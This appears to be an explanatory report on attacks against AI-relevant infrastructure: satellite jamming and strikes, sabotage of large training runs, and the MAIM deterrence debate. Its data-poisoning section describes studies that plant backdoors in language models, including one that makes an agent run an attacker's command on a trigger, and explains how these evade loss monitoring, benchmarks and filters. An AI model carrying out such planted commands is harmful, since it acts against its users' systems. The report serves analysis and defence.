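A powerful jammer also reveals its position. One Ukrainian regiment told Hunder that it had helped hit two jammers, one within hours of its detection, and a crew commander said the drones flew without trouble as soon as the jammer was gone. Russia has adapted. In November Beskrestnov said that it was fielding more jammers, each covering about 25 square kilometres, and camouflaging them (Mukhina 2026, *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*). A week later Ukraine announced that it had hit another jammer (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine says it hit a Russian Starlink jammer in occupied Donetsk Oblast*).

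GPS signals are much easier to jam than Starlink, and in the Gulf the interference has affected far more civilians than soldiers. The Space Review reports that 1,100 vessels near the Strait of Hormuz lost navigation signals or received false positions between 28 February and 30 April 2026. The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported in late June that the interference had eased. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that by November Iran was increasing the interference again, affecting up to 1,000 ships a day. Shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. The spring figure is a two-month total and the autumn figure is a daily peak, so comparing them does not show how much worse the problem became.

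### Spoofing

Spoofing is also reversible in principle, but it can do more harm than jamming because the victim may trust the false signal. A ship's crew may run aground by following a false position, whereas they would know to slow down if they lost GPS. False positions can remain in a database after the transmitter is off, so software that tracks ships or vehicles may keep learning from them.

Iran used spoofing against Starlink terminals during mass protests in January 2026 and briefly knocked people off the internet, according to Samson and Brett. Starlink terminals normally use GPS to find their own position, which they need to know to point their beams at satellites. A false position can therefore break the connection without overpowering Starlink's own signal.

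Interference continued during the war that began on 28 February. The Space Review says the interference disrupted Starlink connectivity in the region by up to 80% at some point in the first two months. It gives no average, and the users included Iranian civilians and protesters, so the figure is weak evidence of what American forces lost.

### Attacks on ground stations

A satellite network also needs antennas on the ground, which ordinary missiles and drones can hit. On 23 June 2025 an Iranian missile attack destroyed a satellite dish at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. The dish belonged to the US military's Wideband Global SATCOM network, according to The Aviationist's *Iranian Attack Destroyed U.S. Satellite Communications Dish at Al Udeid Air Base* (2025).

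Iran repeated the method on a larger scale in 2026. The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Reveals Drone Strike Damage at US Navy Base in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iranian attacks on the base destroyed two large satellite terminals or their protective domes, and that a slow-moving Shahed drone made at least one of the hits. The Washington Post found 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at American bases in the region, including satellite communications sites at Al Udeid.

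This damage to the dish is permanent, but operators can often restore service by routing traffic through another station. Mark Cancian of CSIS and other experts told The Washington Post that they did not think the Iranian attacks as a whole had significantly limited the American bombing campaign. The effect on American communications is unclear, according to The Space Review.

### Lasers and close approaches

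A laser on the ground can dazzle an imaging satellite by shining into its camera as it passes overhead. The camera recovers from a low-power beam, but a stronger one can permanently burn its sensor. In 1997 the US Army tested this on an American satellite and found that even a low-power laser could temporarily blind the sensor. In 2006 American officials said that China had illuminated an American satellite with a laser, apparently without lasting damage. No case of dazzling in the Ukraine or Iran wars has become public. A government whose satellite was dazzled would have reason to keep quiet, since admitting it would reveal to the attacker how well the laser worked. France and Germany have expressed interest in such lasers, according to the Secure World Foundation.

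A satellite can also approach another to inspect it, listen to its signals, jam it from close range, grab it or ram it. The approach itself does no damage, and an observer on the ground usually can't tell which of these the operator intends. At the CSIS panel discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Kari Bingen of CSIS described five Chinese satellites that manoeuvred within a kilometre of each other, two of them within metres. A US Space Force general called this dogfighting. China has also docked two satellites and probably refuelled one from the other. The same skills would be useful for repairing or disabling a satellite.

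The United States does this too. Samson and Brett record American surveillance satellites closely approaching three Chinese ones. Clayton Swope of CSIS suggested at the panel that distance alone is a poor warning sign in low orbit. He worries more when a satellite shares an orbital plane with another country's satellite, because it can then reach that satellite with little fuel, and an ordinary communications or imaging satellite would have no reason to be there. Russia has often put satellites in such positions. The Space Review's *The successful development of Russia’s counterspace activities in LEO and GEO* argues that Russia has developed weapons under the cover of experimental and inspection satellites, and that some are now operational.

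### Missiles and nuclear explosions

The United States, Russia, China and India have all tested weapons that destroy satellites, but no country has used one in war. On 15 November 2021 Russia fired a missile from the ground at Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite about 480 kilometres up. The collision produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their capsules.

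How long debris from a destroyed satellite stays in orbit depends on its altitude. At 480 kilometres, air drag brings most pieces down within a few years, and most of the Cosmos 1408 debris has burned up. China's 2007 test was at about 860 kilometres, and much of its debris is still in orbit. The Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from the four countries' tests, of which 2,773 remain in orbit. Its *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* gave 6,851 and 2,920 a year earlier, so about 200 pieces came down in between. The rest will tend to fall more slowly, since the lowest pieces fall first.

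Debris from a destroyed satellite can hit anyone's satellites, including the attacker's. Several companies want to build data centres in orbit, and a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that an attack on one could endanger unrelated satellites for years.

A nuclear explosion in orbit would be worse still, because it can disable satellites it does not hit. In July 1962 the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, and over the following months the radiation ruined several satellites, including Telstar 1, an early communications satellite launched the day after the test. Such damage is irreversible, and the radiation can last for years.

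In February 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. American officials later described it as a nuclear device that Russia would place in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids. They linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a Russian satellite in an unusual high-radiation orbit, but did not claim that it carried a live warhead. Russia denied the allegation and said the satellite was testing electronics. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. The United States has not published the intelligence behind the allegation. The threat is at least technically credible, since the Starfish Prime test used 1962 technology, but the weapon would also damage the satellites of Russia and its partner China.

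### Safety in numbers

Starlink consists of thousands of fairly cheap satellites in low orbit, each of which passes over a given place in minutes. To cut off coverage of Ukraine by disabling satellites, an attacker would therefore have to disable many across the whole constellation, not just those overhead at the time.

Suppose a constellation has 6,000 satellites, and a terminal can see 20 of them at any moment but needs only one. If an attacker fires 100 missiles and each destroys a satellite, the constellation loses 1.7% of its satellites and the average terminal still sees 19.7. Four launches carrying 25 replacements each would make up the loss.

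To go further, the attacker would need a very large number of missiles. If it destroyed half the satellites at random, the average terminal would still have ten in view, and the chance of losing all 20 that are normally in view would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million. Even after the loss of 90% of the constellation, a terminal would have no satellite in view only about 12% of the time. Capacity would fall much sooner, because half as many satellites can carry only about half as much video. The calculation also leaves out debris, which could destroy further satellites in similar orbits. Even so, the constellation has far more redundancy than KA-SAT, where one satellite carried the entire service.

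Having many satellites gives much less protection when they all depend on the same software, ground systems or owner. On 24 July 2025 a failure in the software that runs Starlink's core network, not an attack, cut service around the world for about two and a half hours, including along the whole Ukrainian front. A similar fault would put all 6,000 satellites in the example above out of service without a missile being fired. Viasat's attackers likewise reached tens of thousands of modems through one management network. A nuclear explosion in orbit is a different kind of common point of failure, since it would irradiate satellites regardless of their quality or age.

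### Who controls Starlink in Ukraine

The control Starlink's owner had over the service mattered more than most of the weapons. In late 2025, Russian drone units were using Starlink terminals to hit vehicles on a main Ukrainian supply road. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that Starlink introduced a speed limit in early 2026 to disconnect terminals on fast-moving drones. Ukrainian drones could continue because they had access to Starshield, the military version of the service.

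A similar limit affected Ukraine in October, when its commanders reported on the 14th that Starshield terminals were cutting out on fast-moving drones. According to Meduza, the threshold was 160 kilometres an hour on the first day, fell to between 60 and 80 the next, and then rose again. Shahed attack drones fly at about 180 kilometres an hour, so a drone limited to less than 160 can't catch one from behind.

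The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) cites two American officials and one Western official who told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, which was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. It also reports a senior US official's denial that the president had ever made such a request. Elon Musk, who runs Starlink's owner, SpaceX, said that the US government controls Starshield and that any limits are up to the military or the president. Starshield relies on the Starlink constellation, so paying for a military service had not given Ukraine an independent network.

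Ukraine's defence minister announced on 24 October that Starlink terminals were working again at more than 400 kilometres an hour, Blann and Morton (2026) reported in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*. By 12 November the speed limits were back and disrupting drone interceptions, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026). Later that month a senior Ukrainian officer said the limits applied only over Russian-occupied territory. They were causing heavy losses of medium-range attack drones there and forcing the military to cancel some missions, according to Myronyshena (2026) in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

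The effect on air defence looks smaller than feared. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that Ukraine's interception rate against Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77% to about 74% during the October limits, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). A change that small over so short a period may have had other causes. Ukraine also has interceptors that don't need a satellite link, and it may have relied on them more.

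Long-range attack drones have fewer alternatives to Starlink, because ordinary radio links don't reach far enough behind the front. Ukraine could make them more autonomous, or connect them through a satellite constellation controlled by a different company and government. Europe's OneWeb is the obvious candidate, but it has about 650 satellites and could replace only part of Starlink's capacity.

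## How a training run can be disrupted, and how it recovers

Jamming or hacking a satellite network interferes with AI that an army already uses, but an attacker who fears a rival's next model would have to disrupt its training. Large training runs break down many times a day even without an attack, and developers have become good at restarting them. They find it much harder to deal with errors that don't stop the run.

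### Why one failure can stop thousands of chips

In each step of a training run, every chip processes its own share of the data. The chips then combine their results, adjust the weights and begin the next step together. In Meta's largest runs, a step takes about 20 seconds. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds only part of it, and when a chip fails, that part of the model is missing.

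Each component rarely fails, but a cluster has so many that failures are frequent. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that chips use to exchange results, gives the example of a cluster of 100,000 chips in which each network link fails once in five years on average. At that rate, some link in the cluster fails about every 26 minutes.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A chip that slows down without failing can also hold back thousands of others, and it is hard to find.

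Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a later Meta run on about 32,000 chips did better, with 95 to 97% useful time. At 100,000 chips, however, they put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes. Scaling the smaller run's failure rate in proportion to the number of chips, assuming eight chips to a server, would give one failure about every 50 minutes. So failures seem to increase faster than the number of chips.

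### What interruptions cost

After a failure, the developer replaces the faulty machine and restarts from the latest checkpoint. Saving checkpoints takes time too, so the developer has to decide how often to do it. Let d be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, t the interval between checkpoints, and M the mean time between failures. The share of time lost is then about

d/t + t/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work that has to be repeated, since a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second, and the total is smallest when t = √(2dM).

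Suppose saving takes 2 minutes and failures come every 180 minutes, roughly the Llama 3 rate. The best interval between saves is about 27 minutes, and the run loses about 15% of its time. If an attacker cuts the time between failures to 45 minutes, the best interval falls to about 13 minutes and the loss doubles to about 30%. Doubling the loss takes four times as many failures because the minimum loss grows with the square root of the failure rate. A developer who kept saving every 27 minutes would lose about 37%.

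To extend a 100-day run to about 121 days, an attacker has to cause 24 extra failures a day for four months without the engineers finding out how.

This calculation leaves out the time it takes to restart. If each restart takes 10 minutes, it adds about 6% to the loss at the normal failure rate and 22% during the attack. The 100-day run then takes about 166 days. But two minutes is now a pessimistic estimate for saving a checkpoint. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at TikTok's owner that saves a checkpoint after every step with less than 0.9% overhead. A failure then destroys almost no work, and nearly all the lost time comes from finding the fault and restarting.

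At 100,000 chips, restarting the whole cluster takes Meta up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that can leave only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. Meta therefore divides the cluster into groups of thousands of chips, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains on different data. If a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others continue, which cuts the interruption to 3 minutes and raises useful training time to 80%. In a test with only 256 chips, Meta found no significant harm to the model's quality.

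According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's system similarly continues with fewer chips after a local failure, losing tens of seconds instead of the 10 minutes or more it used to lose. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) puts useful time at 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained across several data centres, and at 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

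| Training run | Chips | Useful time |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | over 90% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | 93% |
| Meta, later run | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, whole cluster restarts | about 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, only the affected group restarts | about 100,000 | 80% |

The companies may measure useful time differently, and Meta's last two figures are calculated from measured restart times. Still, the figures suggest that visible interruptions tend to slow a run rather than stop it, provided the developer has spare machines. Faster restarts also reduce what a saboteur gains from each failure.

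### Errors that nobody notices

The checkpoint arithmetic holds only if the developer notices a problem at once. Suppose a run produces bad results for ten days before anyone notices. Every checkpoint from those days contains the damage, so the developer has to discard all that work, which on 100,000 chips is 24 million chip-hours. A cautious developer who didn't know when the problem began would restart from an even earlier checkpoint and lose more.

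A slightly defective chip can cause this kind of silent data corruption by accident. Since the chips combine their results at every step, one chip's mistake can affect the whole model. Google expected such corruption to affect training every week or two, according to its report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023).

Corrupted numbers caused 37 interruptions in Meta's run on 32,000 chips, about 5.5% of all its interruptions. Engineers traced the errors to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. At ByteDance, finding the machines behind another such error took more than eight hours of testing.

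Those errors were large enough for somebody to notice. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied errors that go unnoticed. They used 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service, and trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy machine. Developers usually watch the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The loss was nearly identical on the faulty and healthy machines, even as the models' weights drifted apart.

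Models with different weights were usually no worse. When the researchers adapted an existing model to question-answering tasks on these machines, most of the faulty ones produced models about as good as the healthy machine's. The answers differed no more than they would have after reshuffling the training data. But on one machine the loss shot up near the end of a task, and the resulting model got every question wrong.

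The experiments were small, with each model trained on a single machine. They suggest that training tolerates a fair amount of random error, which makes covert sabotage harder. Errors small enough to go unnoticed may do no harm, unless the saboteur knows which errors would damage the model.

Developers now look for silent corruption by repeating calculations. Google used to need many hours to find a faulty machine, and then had to redo many suspect steps. Its newer system immediately repeats any step with odd measurements and compares the results chip by chip. Google's latest chips, Ironwood, also repeat a random sample of their own calculations during idle moments. Jouppi and colleagues report that this sampling has caught defective chips that every other check had missed, so some corruption presumably went unnoticed before.

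Comparing two results is useful only if a healthy machine always gives exactly the same answer. Normally it may not, because chips can add numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding errors. The Chinese company Meituan removed this variation when it trained its LongCat-Flash model, so that engineers could repeat any step and get an identical loss, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025).

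Repeating every step would double the cost of training, so researchers have also built systems that detect signs of corruption and repeat only the suspicious steps. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that recomputing the latest step can effectively limit the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters (weights). This helps only if the system detects the error immediately.

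Detectors miss many faults. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 71% of deliberately introduced faults in one small model and 63% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps. It caught 78 to 86% of faults that changed 100,000 numbers, but only 41 to 43% of those that changed ten.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also leave the hardware alone and poison the data that the model learns from. The best-known experiment is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case the trigger was a certain phrase, which was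 meant to make the models produce gibberish instead of normal text.

About 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were too few. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. This was surprising because earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

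The study did not show that 250 documents can make a leading model lie or sabotage its user's work. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether more complex ones need more documents. Nor did they test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a raw model into a helpful assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, which an outsider couldn't do.

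In later work, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues simulated whether text planted in website comment sections would reach the training data (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026). Only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, and the usual filtering removed most of the planted text. They estimate that about 0.13% of web pages could carry a planted comment into the training data. At that rate, an attacker who needed 250 documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is a lot of work for one person but feasible with automated posting.

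Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, the poisoned text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but less than 3 points of that increase remained after post-training. The smallest model kept a larger share of the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found nearly the opposite with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. The agent with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests that contained an everyday kind of trigger, compared with 13.1%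 for the agent with 600 million parameters. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued it.

The difference may arise because post-training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which could erase a general preference. Clean data without the trigger provides no training signal against the backdoor. Both teams used models far smaller than the leading ones, so either trend might change at larger sizes.

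The agent backdoor also needed many more poisoned documents. The 92.7% result came from poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, in a single run. Even 2,500 is ten times the 250 documents in the 2025 study, so that study's figure is a poor guide to how many more complex behaviour would require.

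### Propaganda in the training data

Some state-linked groups already publish large amounts of text that chatbots may be trained on. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of items. Many developers train their models on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that the archive held about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

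Finding these pages in the archive doesn't prove that any model learned from them, because developers filter the archive before using it. DFRLab tested a large Meta model whose knowledge ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed. Of the older propaganda, the model could reproduce almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, but it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Most pages from a Chinese network had reached the archive without their text, because the crawler does not run the scripts that load it.

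The 250-document study that DFRLab cites as a reason for alarm made models produce gibberish after a trigger, which is quite different from instilling a belief about Ukraine. The experiment by Graf and colleagues is a closer comparison, and post-training removed most of the effect in that case.

Surveys of what chatbots actually tell people mostly measure something else. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can repeat a website that was never in their training data. The results depend heavily on the questions:

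- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, concentrated on topics with little mainstream coverage. Two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.
- The British think tank Demos asked five models about lurid claims from a sanctioned Russian front group. According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 16.6% of answers treated the claims as legitimate and 52% rejected or debunked them.
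- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers about the Latvian election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers but only 4.0% of Latvian ones. The researchers mainly blame the way the assistants search.

Greene and Shapiro argue in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) that earlier studies overstated the problem because they asked a few models a small number of questions. In their larger study, leading chatbots repeated Kremlin propaganda much less often, and when they did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Their finding is compatible with the GDI result, since a chatbot can do well on most questions about Ukraine and badly on obscure ones.

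A developer can fairly easily stop a chatbot from searching a particular site, but removing something the model learned in training is much harder. Seeding propaganda this way does little to hold back a rival's AI, because the propagandist needs the chatbot to work well, or people will stop trusting it.

### What the defences miss

The first defence against poisoned data is to track each document's provenance and prefer trusted sources. This works well against a known propaganda site but less well against a comment on a respectable page, because most filters judge the page as a whole. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or flagging pages where new ones have appeared since the last crawl. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, and that their own poisoned examples read like ordinary text.

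Repeating a calculation on a second machine is a good way to find a faulty chip, but it can't reveal poisoned data, because a working machine trained on the same data will reproduce the same flaw. The method also fails if an intruder has altered the software on both machines, as fast16 did. A developer worried about sabotage would therefore have to repeat some of the work on machines with separately checked software.

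Monitoring the loss curve catches big disturbances, but in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, faulty machines mostly left the curve looking normal. Tests of the finished model can also miss poisoning. The poisoned models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard tests of ability, against 58.3% for the clean ones. Testers would have found the problem only if their tests included the trigger.

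Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out. A developer can limit the agent's permissions, screen its commands and require a person to approve risky ones. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger to use these checks, but they offer little protection against a model that gives slanted advice or writes subtly flawed code, since it may never issue a suspicious command.

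### Could a victim tell sabotage from an accident?

Engineers could rarely identify the cause of a failure from its symptoms alone. At ByteDance, bad data, a programming mistake or a defective chip can each turn the loss into an invalid number. Wan and colleagues traced 62 illegal memory accesses in large jobs over one month, 41 to the engineers' own code and 21 to the infrastructure. The engineers also restarted jobs 9,582 times over three months to adjust code or data, and a fault that appears after such a change could come from the change or from a machine.

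Operators could detect an overly aggressive attacker from the daily failure count. If a cluster normally fails 80 times a day and the failures are independent, the count typically varies by about nine in either direction. An attacker who caused 24 extra failures a day would probably stand out within days. Five extra failures a day could take about two weeks to detect, but they would slow the run much less, by about 8% with 10-minute restarts and only about 1% with 3-minute restarts. Even a clear increase would not prove sabotage, because a bad batch of cables would also cause one.

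The best evidence of sabotage is in the affected machine, but developers have good reasons not to spend long examining it. When ByteDance's system can't quickly find the faulty machine, it removes a whole group of suspect machines so that training can resume. This is sensible when nearly every fault is an accident, but it would also help a saboteur. If the company then wipes and repairs the machines, it may destroy the evidence.

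ByteDance also confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training, though it called reports of the damage exaggerated. Investigators can examine an insider's account and access records, but if the tampering is in the training data, the developer may find the planted documents and still not know who wrote them.

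## The 2025 proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that governments would come to threaten each other's AI training as a matter of policy, and that the threat might keep the peace. It called this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to its own destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

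Others had already suggested attacking data centres to stop dangerous AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Yudkowsky wanted states to enforce a treaty this way, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that states would sabotage each other out of fear, even without a treaty.

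### Why states would attack before the AI exists

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government that sees a rival close to building it has reason to fear that the rival will lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Even a rival that kept control could use the system to develop weapons that nobody else can match, and perhaps to disable other countries' nuclear forces. The rival's promise to use the system peacefully wouldn't help much, because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

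The threatened government therefore has a reason to sabotage the project while it is unfinished and vulnerable. If every government understands this, each can expect its own attempt at AI dominance to fail, and may decide not to make one. Russia is an important case because it has little chance of achieving dominance first. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version of the argument published in TIME, predicts that neither Vladimir Putin nor Xi Jinping would stand by while the United States gained a monopoly.

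The proposal assumes that a modest lead in AI can turn into an overwhelming one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt this. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025, and point out that it could probably steal an American model if it fell further behind. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the gap could widen quickly during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. If such systems made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

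Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will emerge slowly, through many small steps at different times in different fields. He also argues that discoveries will still need years of testing and manufacturing. If so, a rival may never reach a moment when it has to choose between attacking and submitting.

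### The escalation ladder

The 2025 paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder:

1. **Espionage**, to find out what the rival is building.
2. **Covert sabotage**, such as degrading a training run so that the developer blames faulty hardware.
3. **Open cyberattacks** on data centres or their power supply.
4. **Physical strikes** on the same targets.
5. **Wider hostilities**, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

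Starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, describes further steps. An attacker could hire local criminals to cut a data centre's cables, or could assassinate leading researchers. The most extreme step it lists is setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics across a continent.

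Hendrycks and his co-authors also proposed measures to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, and keep discussing this as the technology changes. They would develop cyberattacks good enough to make missiles unnecessary, and build data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people. They would also agree on inspections, perhaps with AI tools and with chips that report their location, so that they didn't have to rely on spies alone or risk bombing a data centre that only ran a chatbot.

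The proposal requires everyone's AI projects to stay somewhat insecure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that security has to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should avoid the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop the most capable state agencies.

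It is hard to leave AI systems vulnerable to sabotage without also exposing them to theft, because an agency that can corrupt a training run can probably copy the model weights too. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article considers this acceptable, since theft also narrows the gap between rivals. That reasoning works if the fear is domination by the other side, but a second government with a copy increases the risk that somebody will lose control of the system.

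### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name suggests a closer resemblance to MAD than there is:

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state wants to prevent | A nuclear attack | A rival's bid for AI dominance |
| When it acts | After the attack has begun | Before the project is finished |
| What its action does | Devastates the attacker's country | Delays or wrecks the project |
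| What it depends on | Weapons that survive a first strike | A project that rivals can see and reach |

MAIM, at least on its lower steps, is deterrence by denial, because rivals would prevent a state from succeeding in building the AI, while MAD is deterrence by punishment. Mazarr thinks this reverses Cold War logic, because nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay permanently ready to strike first.

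Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work, including an unmistakable trigger, a visible attack, a known attacker and near-certain retaliation. They find that AI meets none of them clearly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test because MAIM works by prevention. A state therefore doesn't need forces that survive an attack, and the victim doesn't need to know who the saboteur was, since a government may give up on a project it expects to fail.

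This is a fair reply, but it is hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild sabotage to warn that a line has been crossed. A large cluster breaks down many times a day, so an anonymous fault would probably look like another routine hardware failure. To send a warning, the attacker has to make sure that the victim recognises it as one, and then it loses the protection of secrecy.

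### A simple illustration

If a rival detects a project in time with probability p and disables a detected project with probability q, the project survives with probability 1 − pq.

With invented values of 0.9 for p and 0.8 for q, the project has a 28% chance of surviving. With 0.5 for both, it has a 75% chance. The attacker has to be good at both detecting the project and sabotaging it, because even a perfect weapon is no use against a project that nobody has noticed.

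Whether 28% is low enough to deter a government depends on what it hopes to gain. Let V be the value of success and C the cost of having the project wrecked. An attempt is worthwhile on average if

(1 − pq)V > pqC

With the first pair of numbers, that is true whenever the prize is worth more than about 2.6 times the loss. With the second pair, the prize only has to be worth a third of the loss. If a government values success at ten times the loss, its rivals have to raise pq above 91%, so p and q both have to be around 95%.

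MIRI makes the same point without algebra. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the prize as lasting world dominance and the alternative as subjugation or worse, and a government that believed this might accept very poor odds. MIRI acknowledges that leaders tend to dislike risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment may deter them even when the average outcome favours trying. A rival can also increase C by threatening to attack other targets, but such threats are at the top of the escalation ladder.

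### Would a rival notice in time?

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks p is the weak point. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he objects that the plan relies too heavily on watching chips, data centres and computing power. Better algorithms can matter as much, and satellites can't photograph them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, developed for much less than comparable American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

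Arnold has three further worries. A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. The work is spread over many companies, each with several sites. And the spying itself could cause a crisis, because an agency that learns enough to judge a rival's progress has usually learned enough to copy it.

If the United States misses a real bid for superintelligence, China could gain the decisive lead that MAIM is supposed to prevent. If it mistakes a national cloud computing programme for such a bid, it could start a needless war. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. For example, if 5 out of 100 large AI projects are genuine bids, and an agency recognises 80% of those but misreads 10% of the rest, it will raise 4 correct alarms and about 10 false ones.

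Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than their proposal, since states would be frightened and badly informed even without it. They also say that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, and that inspections would improve visibility further. MIRI finds the argument about inspections circular, because a state is supposed to win them by threatening sabotage but can't tell when to carry out the threat without them. The state could threaten something easier to find, such as ordinary data centres, but the other side would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

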